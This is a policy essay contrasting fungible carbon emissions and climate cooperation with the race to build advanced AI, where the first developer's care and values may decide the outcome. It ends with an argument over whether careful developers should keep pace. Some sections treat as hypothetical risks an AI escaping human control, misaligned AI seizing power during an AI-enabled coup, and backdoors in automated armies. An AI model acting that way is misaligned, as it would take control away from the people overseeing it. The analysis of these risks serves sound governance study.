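# Why it matters who develops advanced AI first when it does not matter who emits a ton of carbon

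## Why it does not matter who emits a ton of carbon

Climate change and the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are both problems that call for shared restraint. Each emitter or AI company gains from going ahead, while the risk falls on everyone. Climate agreements are therefore an obvious model for agreements on AI, but the two problems differ in a way that affects how an AI agreement could work. Carbon dioxide emissions are fungible, meaning that a ton has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. The companies and states that build advanced AI may not be interchangeable in this way, because they differ in how carefully they work and in what they would do with the technology. The outcome may then depend on who develops it first, and a developer that takes more care than its rivals has to ask whether slowing down alone would make the world safer or more dangerous.

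According to the EPA, the environmental regulator of the United States, greenhouse gases last long enough in the atmosphere to become well mixed, so their concentration is roughly the same all over the world "regardless of the source of the emissions". A ton of carbon dioxide from a power station in Poland and a ton from a cement works in Vietnam add to the same stock. By contrast, the harm from a ton of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, depends on where it is emitted, so a treaty on sulphur has to deal with the location of the sources as well as the total.

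Warming, moreover, follows the running total of carbon dioxide. In the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, describe a near-linear relationship between cumulative human emissions and the warming they cause. The best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tons, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. In symbols:

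ΔT ≈ k × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

Here ΔT is the warming, each e is the cumulative emissions of one emitter, and k is the warming per ton. The coefficient k has no subscript because it is the same for every emitter, at roughly half a trillionth of a degree per ton. Scientists are unsure of its value by a factor of about two, but that uncertainty is the same for every emitter.

Emissions of carbon dioxide are interchangeable whatever their source, but they are not interchangeable with emissions of other gases. Methane and carbon dioxide act over different periods, so any exchange rate between them depends on the metric chosen, and that choice affects the date at which a country's combined emissions count as zero. Removing carbon dioxide from the air also very nearly reverses the effect of emitting it, but perhaps not exactly. Allan and colleagues estimate that a ton removed lowers the concentration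 by up to 10% less than a ton emitted raises it, depending on how much is removed.

Because only the total counts, governments can state a common target as a single number. To stop warming at a given level, the world must keep all future emissions within a carbon budget and bring net emissions to zero by the time the budget runs out. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tons for the year, which would add about 0.02°C at the best estimate above. The project calculates that at most 150 billion tons remain if warming is to stay at 1.5°C in the long run, the news agency dpa-AFX reports in *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). That is less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

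Fungibility also allows the parties to trade their shares. In an emissions trading system, a government caps total emissions, issues permits up to the cap and lets firms buy and sell them. Suppose one firm can cut a ton for €20 and another only for €80. If the first cuts an extra ton and sells its spare permit to the second for €50, both are €30 better off and total emissions are unchanged. According to Copeland and Taylor, the standard analysis in environmental economics is that free trade in permits should minimise the global cost of reducing carbon, because carbon is a uniformly mixed pollutant. In 2025, 38 such systems were in operation, covering about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*).

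One country's extra cuts can make up for another's shortfall. If one country cuts a million tons less than it promised and another cuts a million tons more, the warming is the same as if both had kept their promises. The second country may well feel cheated, though, and that matters a good deal to whether it signs the next agreement.

### Games with a common threshold

Researchers have studied climate cooperation in the laboratory using a common pot of money, which adds up in the same way as carbon dioxide in the air. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the collective-risk game. Six players received €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into the pot. The group needed €120 by the end, half of its money, or an average of €2 per player per round.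 If it reached the target, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost those savings with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, which they knew from the start.

Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target when the risk was 90%, one when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

Incentives explain much of this pattern. A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps the other €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So the groups at 10% risk had no financial reason to reach the target, and those at 50% had little. The five failures at 90% are harder to excuse, since their members stood to gain a lot from success. Those groups missed the target by a small margin, but they faced the same 90% risk as if they had paid nothing.

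Real negotiators can talk to one another and do not know exactly where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, built both features into a game with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, playing in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips for the group at 10 cents each, and up to ten more at €1 each. The cheap chips stood for ordinary emission cuts and the expensive ones for a technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air, but the experimenters did not tell the students that the game had anything to do with climate. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

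Ten groups played this version. For another ten, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. For ten more, the loss was fixed, but a spinning wheel set the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had bought. The last ten faced both uncertainties.

| What the players did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Mean target proposed | Mean pledge per player | Mean chips bought by the group |
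|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 |
| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but all 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold failed to reach it. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance of safety. The other four had a chance of 20% at best, and all of them lost when the wheel was spun. Players in these 20 groups proposed higher targets than players who knew the threshold and pledged slightly more, but they bought about half as many chips.

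The prices explain why. With a known threshold of 150, a player who expects the other nine to buy 15 chips each can save €5 by leaving out the five expensive ones, but then the group misses the threshold and that player loses €15, so keeping the pledge is the better choice. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the first 100 raises the chance of safety by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip returns, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. The group would therefore do best to buy 200 chips, but no single member has a reason to pay for the chips beyond 100.

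Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges less reliable. When the players knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed did so because one member in each bought far fewer. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of players bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg used these results to interpret the climate negotiations of the time, in which countries had agreed on a limit of 2°C but then pledged too little to meet it.

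Other experiments support the main result, with some qualifications. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty did the most harm when players did not even know the odds. Early signs of willingness to contribute helped. The amount of uncertainty also matters. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested a dividing line predicted by theory, with cooperation holding where the uncertainty is small and failing where it is large. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews this literature, cites evidence that players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none.

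The games of 2008 and 2012 differ in size, length and whether the players can talk, but in both, a group's success depends on the sum of its contributions. If one player pays in €10 and another €30, the pot is the same as if they had swapped amounts or paid €20 each. This is a fair assumption for carbon dioxide, but success in other problems depends on the largest single effort, or the smallest, instead of the total.

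### Carbon leakage

The main exception within climate policy is carbon leakage, the part of one party's emissions cuts that is offset because others emit more. When a country puts a price on carbon, its steel and cement become more expensive to make, and factories elsewhere may take customers and investment from its producers. The country also burns less fuel, which lowers the world price of fuel and encourages others to burn more. Leakage can also be negative, meaning that emissions abroad fall, when the carbon price leads firms to develop cleaner technology that then spreads to other countries.

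Leakage depends on how dirty the replacement production is. Suppose a steelworks that emits one ton of carbon dioxide per ton of steel closes, and a foreign plant that emits two tons per ton takes over half of its output. Emissions abroad rise by as much as emissions at home fall, so leakage is 100% and global emissions stay the same, even though the world makes less steel. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but the emissions from making a ton of steel depend on the producer. Here it does begin to matter who cuts production and who replaces it.

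Chen and colleagues pooled the research on emissions trading. Average leakage across 25 modelling studies was 27%, so for every 100 tons a trading system cuts at home, emissions elsewhere rise by 27 tons. The estimates range from −8% to 90%, so the average is only a rough guide, and it is higher than in earlier reviews, which relied mainly on models of the whole economy. The observed data are more mixed. Three studies of international trade in goods show no statistically significant leakage when combined, though most of the research covers years when the European Union gave its vulnerable industries generous free permits. Four studies of investment show firms moving it away from regulated places. Some of the modelling studies also find that resources shift within a sector towards unregulated firms that pollute more.

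In the pooled models, the leakage rate is about 5 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of global emissions under the cap. Leakage also depends on which countries join. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% when China takes part alongside the European Union, because China's market is so large and its production so energy-intensive.

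A border carbon charge tackles the problem by putting the same carbon price on imports as on domestic goods. The European Union created its version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), to replace the free permits, and it has been fully in force since January 2026 (Neder, *A guide to the EU CBAM*, 2026). It applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (The Brussels Times, *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*, 2026).

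The importer has to buy one certificate for each ton of carbon dioxide equivalent emitted in making the goods, less an adjustment for any free permits that EU producers still receive and any carbon price already paid abroad. SteelOrbis' *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* gives 30 September 2027 as the first deadline for handing in certificates, for goods imported during 2026. The certificate price follows the EU's own permit auctions and was €82.32 for the third quarter of 2026, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026). Before the adjustments, steel whose production emitted two tons of carbon dioxide carries a charge of about €165, and steel whose production emitted one ton carries half that, so the dirtier producer loses the advantage of being outside the EU's system.

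The charge only partly remedies leakage. In the pooled models of Chen and colleagues, border adjustments lower leakage by about 8 percentage points, but most of the average leakage remains. A charge on imported goods cannot stop other countries from burning the fuel that Europe no longer buys. The EU is still working on the design, and the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) announced a provisional deal with the European Parliament on 1 December to strengthen the mechanism.

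Even with leakage, total emissions determine how much the world warms. There may be no equivalent total for AI risk. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time. One danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The first developer is whichever of them first builds AI capable enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe. If two frontier developers differ in how well they guard against misalignment, swapping which one is first changes the risk even when their combined restraint stays the same. Equal pledges of restraint may fail for that reason.

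## How the outcome can depend on who is first

It matters who is first if swapping the first developer, A, with the runner-up, B, would change the expected outcome (the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). The comparison keeps everything else the same, including when the first system arrives, what it can do, how long the runner-up takes to catch up, and the laws in force. If the swap would not change the expected outcome, the two developers are interchangeable.

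Emitters of carbon dioxide are interchangeable by this test, since exchanging e₁ and e₂ in the formula for warming changes nothing.

To judge whether it matters who is first, we can imagine swapping one developer for another while keeping the arrival date the same. The date has to stay fixed because a developer that hurries to overtake a rival may bring the technology forward by a year for everyone, and losing that year may do harm even if the better developer wins. We also have to consider how each developer would really behave once it was in front, which may differ from what it promised earlier. Two companies with very different safety policies might skip the same precautions under pressure, in which case swapping them would change nothing. The swap would also make no difference if every developer would lose control of such a system, as some researchers believe.

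### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. Economists usually assume that contributions to a public good add up, as they do in the carbon budget and the collective-risk game. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described two alternatives in 1983. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount that everyone gets, and under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution does. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the 1983 paper, gives the formula for the weakest-link rule.

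Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here X is the amount of the good that everyone enjoys, and each x is one party's contribution. If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 8, then X is 15 under the sum, 2 under the weakest link and 8 under the best shot.

In *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett (2007), co-author of the threshold experiments in Magdeburg, applies these distinctions to international politics, using the examples of deflecting asteroids, eradicating polio and limiting climate change. The philosopher Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of the book that one capable country could build a missile system that protects the whole world from an asteroid, while polio disappears only if every country takes part. Limiting climate change lies in between. It requires most of the large emitters to take part, but not Monaco and Montenegro,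 whose emissions are too small to matter.

How contributions combine affects how far one party can make up for another, and so how tempting it is to leave the work to others. When contributions add up, an extra unit from anyone helps. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that shirks worsens the outcome for everyone, including itself, and no other country can make up the shortfall. Under the best-shot rule, a country whose neighbour is already doing the job gains nothing by joining in. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed the theoretical prediction that players free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

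Under all three rules, however, the countries are interchangeable. If the country that contributed 2 and the country that contributed 8 swap their efforts, X is still 15, 2 or 8, depending on the rule. For example, an asteroid misses the Earth whether China or the United States deflects it.

A race to build a decisive AI system follows a different rule. Let x now stand for how carefully each developer works, and w for the developer that arrives first. Then

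X = x_w

Only the first developer's level of care affects the outcome, and the fastest developer is not necessarily the most careful. If three developers have care levels of 2, 5 and 8, the world gets 8 when the most careful one finishes first and 2 when the least careful one does. The order in which they finish can therefore change the outcome even if none of them changes how carefully it works.

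### The free driver

Solar geoengineering is a closer parallel within climate policy. Under this proposal, aircraft would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere to block about 1% of incoming sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo did much the same in 1991, cooling the Earth by about 0.5°C for a year or two. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford by itself.

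Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem. Cooling the planet is cheap, so the country that wants the most cooling can set the level for everyone, and the world may do too much. The opposite happens with cutting emissions, which is so expensive that countries leave it to others and the world does too little. Suppose five countries would like 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1°C of cooling. If nobody stops the country that wants 1°C, all five get 1°C, along with any damage to the ozone layer and the weather. As with the asteroid, the largest effort determines the outcome, but here four of the five countries would have preferred a smaller one.

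Weitzman proposes that countries vote on geoengineering, with a supermajority required for any increase. He weighs the loss from too much geoengineering against the loss from too little, much as a jury should need a large majority to convict if punishing an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. In his model, this rule produces the best outcome for the group as a whole without any payments between countries. He describes the model as exploratory and its assumptions as very strong. The vote also has to bind the countries that lose it, since a losing country could still afford the aircraft to carry out geoengineering alone.

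The speed of AI development also has a free driver. If developers disagree about how much risk is acceptable, the one that accepts the most can go ahead while the others are still testing, and everyone lives with the consequences. Far fewer parties could do this than could cool the planet, because most countries have no company developing frontier AI.

In geoengineering, 1°C of cooling is the same whichever country's aircraft produce it, so the free driver is still interchangeable in that respect. But a developer that goes ahead with a powerful AI system also decides how to build it and what to use it for.

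### Which rule fits which risk

Misuse of AI by outsiders is close to a weakest-link problem. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, gives the example of biological weapons in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He reports that the company's tests in mid-2025 suggested AI models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Anthropic therefore runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers, which on some models account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Some other companies do the same, but not all. Someone who wants a weapon will look for a model without classifiers, so the public is only as safe as the most poorly guarded model that is good enough to help. If one such model has no classifiers, another company achieves very little by doubling its spending on them. Which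 of the two models appeared first mainly affects when the danger begins.

Safety research is more like the asteroid. If one developer publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is pursuing its own goals, every other developer can use it. Part of Anthropic's stated strategy is for careful companies to invent safer methods and then press the rest to adopt them, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company does not have to be first for this to work, though Amodei believes it works better if the company is at the front.

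The rule X = x_w applies when the first capable system determines much of the outcome before a second one exists. The system might escape human control and prevent people from regaining control, or its owner might use it to gain power that nobody can later take away. These two dangers need separate treatment because a developer can be good at preventing one and bad at preventing the other.

### Safety and values

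Let q be the probability that the first system escapes its developer's control, and let V be the worth of what the developer does with the system if it stays under control. If loss of control counts as zero and the best realistic use of the system counts as 1, then

expected outcome = (1 − q) × V

As Amodei argues, q depends on a developer's safety practice: how carefully it trains its model, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it is willing or obliged to hold the model back when something looks wrong. V depends on the aims of whoever controls the system and on the laws and institutions that constrain them. A careful developer has a low q, but its V could still be high or low. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

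| Developer | q | V | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| B with perfect control | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| C with weaker control | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.20 |

A and B are equally safe, each with a risk of 0.2, but the expected outcome is 0.80 if A is first and 0.32 if B is first. Even perfect control would raise B's expected outcome only to 0.40. A's risk could rise from 0.2 to 0.68 before its expected outcome fell to B's 0.32.

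Much therefore depends on how far apart the two values of V are. Someone who puts B's V at 0.9 instead of 0.4 should accept a risk of no more than 0.28 from A to keep B from being first. Two people can agree about the danger of losing control and still disagree about whether to race, because one of them thinks much worse of the rival.

Developer C has a negative V, so the usual advice about safety is reversed. The better C controls its system, the worse the expected outcome, because loss of control would at least keep the system out of C's hands. A negative V is a strong claim because it describes a world worse than loss of control, which is set at zero and could mean human extinction. A government could make life much worse than it is today and still have a positive V. Someone might reasonably give a negative value to a permanent regime of torture, but a low positive V seems easier to defend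 for most of the rivals that people worry about. If a rival's V is positive, helping it control its system improves the outcome, provided that the help does not also make the rival more likely to be first.

The formula treats q and V as separate, but they may be linked. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with weapons or institutions and can no longer rely on other people to keep it in check. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power, a reader argues that this would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The reader adds that a successful coup would be evidence of good control, since the AI would have handed the power back to the person who gave the orders. Even so, a plan to seize power could raise q while lowering V.

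### Authoritarian states

The most prominent argument about values is that an authoritarian state must not be first. Amodei's version in *The Adolescence of Technology* begins with repression at home. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the same constraint. A government that antagonises its police and soldiers too much risks a coup, and officers ordered to fire on a crowd may not obey. Automated security forces would weaken both checks, and AI surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew.

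Amodei then considers conquest by a country whose armed forces have AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI could direct swarms of autonomous drones, break into an opponent's computers, spread personalised propaganda and plan strategy. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that a country with such a system facing one three years behind would be like Marines from the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen.

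Nuclear weapons might deter an attack, but Amodei fears that powerful AI could locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, or that a takeover by propaganda and surveillance would never present a clear moment for retaliation. Other countries might build defences, but he expects these to work only if the defenders have comparable AI. Recursive self-improvement could upset that balance of power, because once AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, the leader may pull further ahead with each generation. Amodei therefore wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and chip-making equipment and to form a coalition that shares them among its members. In November 2026 he called for slowing down at the frontier, but still rejected a halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

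Amodei lists the Chinese Communist Party as his greatest worry, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. This ranking depends on each developer's chance of being first as well as its V. North Korea is more repressive than China, but Amodei is less worried about it because it has no significant AI industry. A developer with a terrible V and no chance of being first adds little to the expected harm, while one with a fairly good V can deserve close attention if it is very likely to win.

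The argument supports a difference in V but cannot establish its size. Automated repression is a plausible risk, given how China's government already uses surveillance, especially against the Uyghurs. It is much less certain that an AI lead would let any country dominate the rest. A government's values can also change during a race, so the relevant V is that of whoever is in power when the system arrives.

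Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, calls Amodei's January essay partly a marketing message because its remedies match Anthropic's position in the market, though he does not think Amodei is insincere. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

### Power within democracies

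If an authoritarian state is dangerous because a few people could rule without anyone else's cooperation, the same danger exists outside such states. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, but one carried out with advanced AI might need only a few. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers AI systems that companies use internally before release, describes a hypothetical executive who, along with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model. Without oversight, members of that group could begin using it to consolidate their own power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that someone could take over an automated army through a backdoor or through instructions that insiders had planted.

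Amodei accepts much of this. He warns that because AI tools need so few operators, a democratic government could use them to get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army on its own people. He adds that some of those safeguards are already eroding. He also lists AI companies as a danger, though he finds this "somewhat awkward" as the head of one, and writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

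V therefore depends on the people who can actually give the system orders, rather than on the country or company as such. Suppose a democratic developer has a V of 1 if its institutions hold and 0.2 if a small group seizes the system, and the chance of a seizure is 20%. Its overall V is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. This is still far above developer B's 0.4, and the chance of a seizure would have to reach 75% for the two to be equal. On these numbers it still matters who is first, but a company could raise its V substantially by preventing any small group from using its best model in secret.

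A more radical view is that no company or state should have a decisive lead. On this view, unchecked power would lower V for almost anyone who held it, so the size of the lead matters more than who holds it. Replacing the leader with another developer that had an equally large lead would change little, while shortening the lead would help a lot.

Spreading power has much in its favor, but it also has risks. Amodei points out that a balance of power between states may not protect their citizens. Several autocracies could each use AI to repress their own population even if none could conquer another. Having more developers with powerful systems also means that more systems could escape. If each of three developers has a probability q = 0.2 of losing control, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Whether that is fatal depends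 on whether the systems still under control can contain any that escape. If they can, three developers may be safer than one.

### Hard cases

A developer can lose its lead through theft. The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to develop it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that insiders or outside attackers could steal them. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and has its own V. Suppose A is first with an expected outcome of 0.80, but there is an even chance that a thief copies the weights and determines the result instead, with an expected outcome of 0.32. The average is 0.56. A developer that trains its models very carefully but guards them badly may therefore be a worse choice to be first than a slightly less careful one with better security.

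A developer may also publish its system's weights for anyone to download and modify, which is called an open-weight release. No small group then has sole control of the system, which reduces part of the worry about concentrated power. But the risk of misuse then depends on the least responsible user, because any user can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. If one developer would publish its weights and another would keep them secret, the outcome depends greatly on which is first, even if both have good intentions and equal technical skill.

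Several developers might build advanced AI within weeks of one another. If recursive self-improvement is fast enough for a lead of a few weeks to be decisive, the order still matters. If it is slower, the outcome depends more on which developers are in the leading group than on their order. Swapping the first and third would change almost nothing, but replacing one of them with a more careful developer could still lower the risk, since any of their systems might escape.

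Whether the first system brings a lasting advantage depends partly on whether growth speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a case in which the leader is on the same growth curve as everyone else, but further along it. If the leader stays exactly a year ahead and capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. If growth speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same one-year lead makes it about 4,000 times as capable. A leader can also make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on a huge scale, for example, or by shaping regulation in its own favour.

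If none of that happens, rivals catch up and the first developer's values matter much less, because it cannot impose them on anyone for long. Its safety practices may matter as much as before, because a system that escapes in the first month may do damage that nobody can undo.

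## The argument that careful developers should keep pace

If the outcome depends on who is first, a developer that takes more care than its rivals has a reason not to fall behind them. To keep pace is to stay at or near the frontier of capability, and to cede the lead is to slow down or stop while rivals continue. The argument for keeping pace has four premises:

1. Someone will build the system soon, whatever any one developer does.
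2. Developers differ materially in the risk that their systems would carry.
3. The careful developer will still be careful when it matters.
4. Its participation adds less risk to the race than its presence removes.

Therefore the careful developer should keep pace.

The argument needs all four premises. If premise 1 is false, the careful developer could prevent the danger, or delay it for a long time, by stopping. If premise 2 is false, the careful developer would only be taking the place of an equally safe rival. The conclusion is also only that keeping pace is better than ceding the lead. Keeping pace may still leave a risk that hardly anyone would accept if they had a choice.

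### Who makes the argument

Anthropic has built the argument into its official policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Version 3 dropped that commitment. Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on many developers. If one of them paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do their own safety work. The company says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

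Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong case that using or stealing it would not make even a team backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own development work and published reports on the risks, but it does not promise to meet the standard it recommends for the industry if others ignore it.

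Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, made a similar case in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. They think an effective slowdown would probably be good, but not one that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up". They write that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is.

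The choice is older than these documents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, described two ways of looking at it in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes (Karnofsky 2021). In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building advanced AI too fast or too recklessly, so the priority is to coordinate and gain time. In the "competition" frame, it matters most which countries, companies and people are in charge when advanced AI arrives. Karnofsky took both seriously, but he feared that people would overrate competition because they find it more exciting to help good people beat bad ones than to avoid an impersonal disaster, they are too sure who the good people are, and the work that follows from this frame tends to be lucrative.

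All of these authors now have a stake in the answer. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and his wife is its president and one of its founders (80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025). When Favaro and Clark published their piece, Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and it expected its annualised revenue to reach $50 billion by the end of that month, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025 (Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected*). Days before the piece appeared, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public (Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?*, 2026).

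These interests matter more for some premises than for others. Outsiders can judge for themselves whether rivals would carry on without Anthropic, but they have much less evidence about how careful Anthropic would be under pressure, and must rely largely on the company's own word. Keeping pace is no evidence that a company is careful, because one that cared only about profit would do the same.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

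In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky defends premise 1 by arguing that too many AI developers do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the danger or do not mind it. Many people who worry about AI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would like to go slower but none dares to do so alone. Karnofsky thinks this explains almost nothing. If Anthropic dropped out, he argues, the developers who do not want to slow down would be delighted, and they would find it easier to recruit people who want to work at the frontier.

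Karnofsky then considers a larger withdrawal, in which everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous refuses any involvement with AI companies. He expects that progress would slow slightly because fewer talented people would work on it, but that the remaining developers would get the money and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but he thinks the withdrawal would do harm on balance.

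This fits awkwardly with the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which Anthropic attributes the change in its approach to a "collective action problem". If rivals would prefer joint restraint, a careful developer that simply keeps pace may be missing a chance to make a deal. If they see no danger, they will not accept an offer of joint restraint, and only regulation or better evidence would slow them down. Some rivals may fit each description.

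Karnofsky was giving an insider's impression, and attitudes can change. By November 2026, Amodei could point to a White House accord that called for steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A developer can accept evaluators without being willing to slow down, but the accord is some evidence that rivals' views are less fixed than premise 1 requires.

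The word "soon" also matters. A careful developer that leads by six months can delay the system by up to six months if it stops, while one in third place can delay it very little. Favaro and Clark report that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. They allow that progress could stall, perhaps for lack of chips or electricity, but think this unlikely. If progress did stall, a careful developer would give up much less by slowing down, since its rivals would be stuck too.

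### Three versions of the argument

People who say that careful developers should keep pace can mean different things by it, and each version needs its own evidence.

In one version of the argument, the careful developer should try to be first. Supporters of this version have to show that the developer can win, that its system would be safer than a rival's when finished, and that the first system determines much of what follows. Amodei writes that the strategy of his company, Anthropic, does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he applies this version to countries when he insists that authoritarian states must not be first.

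Karnofsky mentions another version of the argument in Cold Takes. Someone who cares mainly about caution might still want one country to hurry, so that it gains a clear lead and can then take its time. Suppose a developer's haste brings advanced AI forward by twelve months and gives the developer a six-month lead. It spends four of those six months on safety work and still finishes two months ahead of its rival. The world loses twelve months of preparation and gains four, which is worthwhile only if the later months are worth at least three times as much as the earlier ones.

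A lead may be useful late in development, because researchers could study the dangerous system, or something close to it, with help from AI. Karnofsky believes that even a few months with AI of roughly human ability could yield millions of person-years of work. Ten million copies working for three months would provide 2.5 million. But this version of the argument depends on conditions that nobody can know in advance. The lead has to be long enough to be useful, rivals must not close it by copying or theft, and the developer has to be willing to use it for this research when the time comes.

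Amodei accepts the version based on influence, the "Race to the Top" described earlier. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The 80,000 Hours interview covers other routes to influence, such as developing safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, trying out policies that regulators could later require, and gathering evidence about what advanced AI can do.

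This version requires evidence that rivals adopted a practice they would not have adopted without the careful developer. It also requires less speed than the other versions, since a company could influence its rivals from a close second place. Even so, Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback, because "being ahead also accelerates the field".

It is easy to switch between versions of this argument without noticing. Even if rivals have copied a company's safeguard, that does not show the company would use a lead to work on safety. And a company that only wants influence cannot use that aim to justify having the world's most capable model.

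### The break-even condition

The costs and benefits of keeping pace can be set against each other in a simple model. Suppose that the careful developer and its rival would use the technology equally well, so that they differ only in the risk of catastrophe. Let

- p = the chance that the careful developer is first if it keeps pace
- p₀ = the chance that it is first if it cedes the lead
- qC = the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer is first
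- qR = the risk of catastrophe if the rival is first
- a = the risk that the added competition brings, whoever is first

The total risk is then

Keeping pace: p × qC + (1 − p) × qR + a

Ceding the lead: p₀ × qC + (1 − p₀) × qR

Subtracting one from the other shows that keeping pace is better only if

(p − p₀) × (qR − qC) > a

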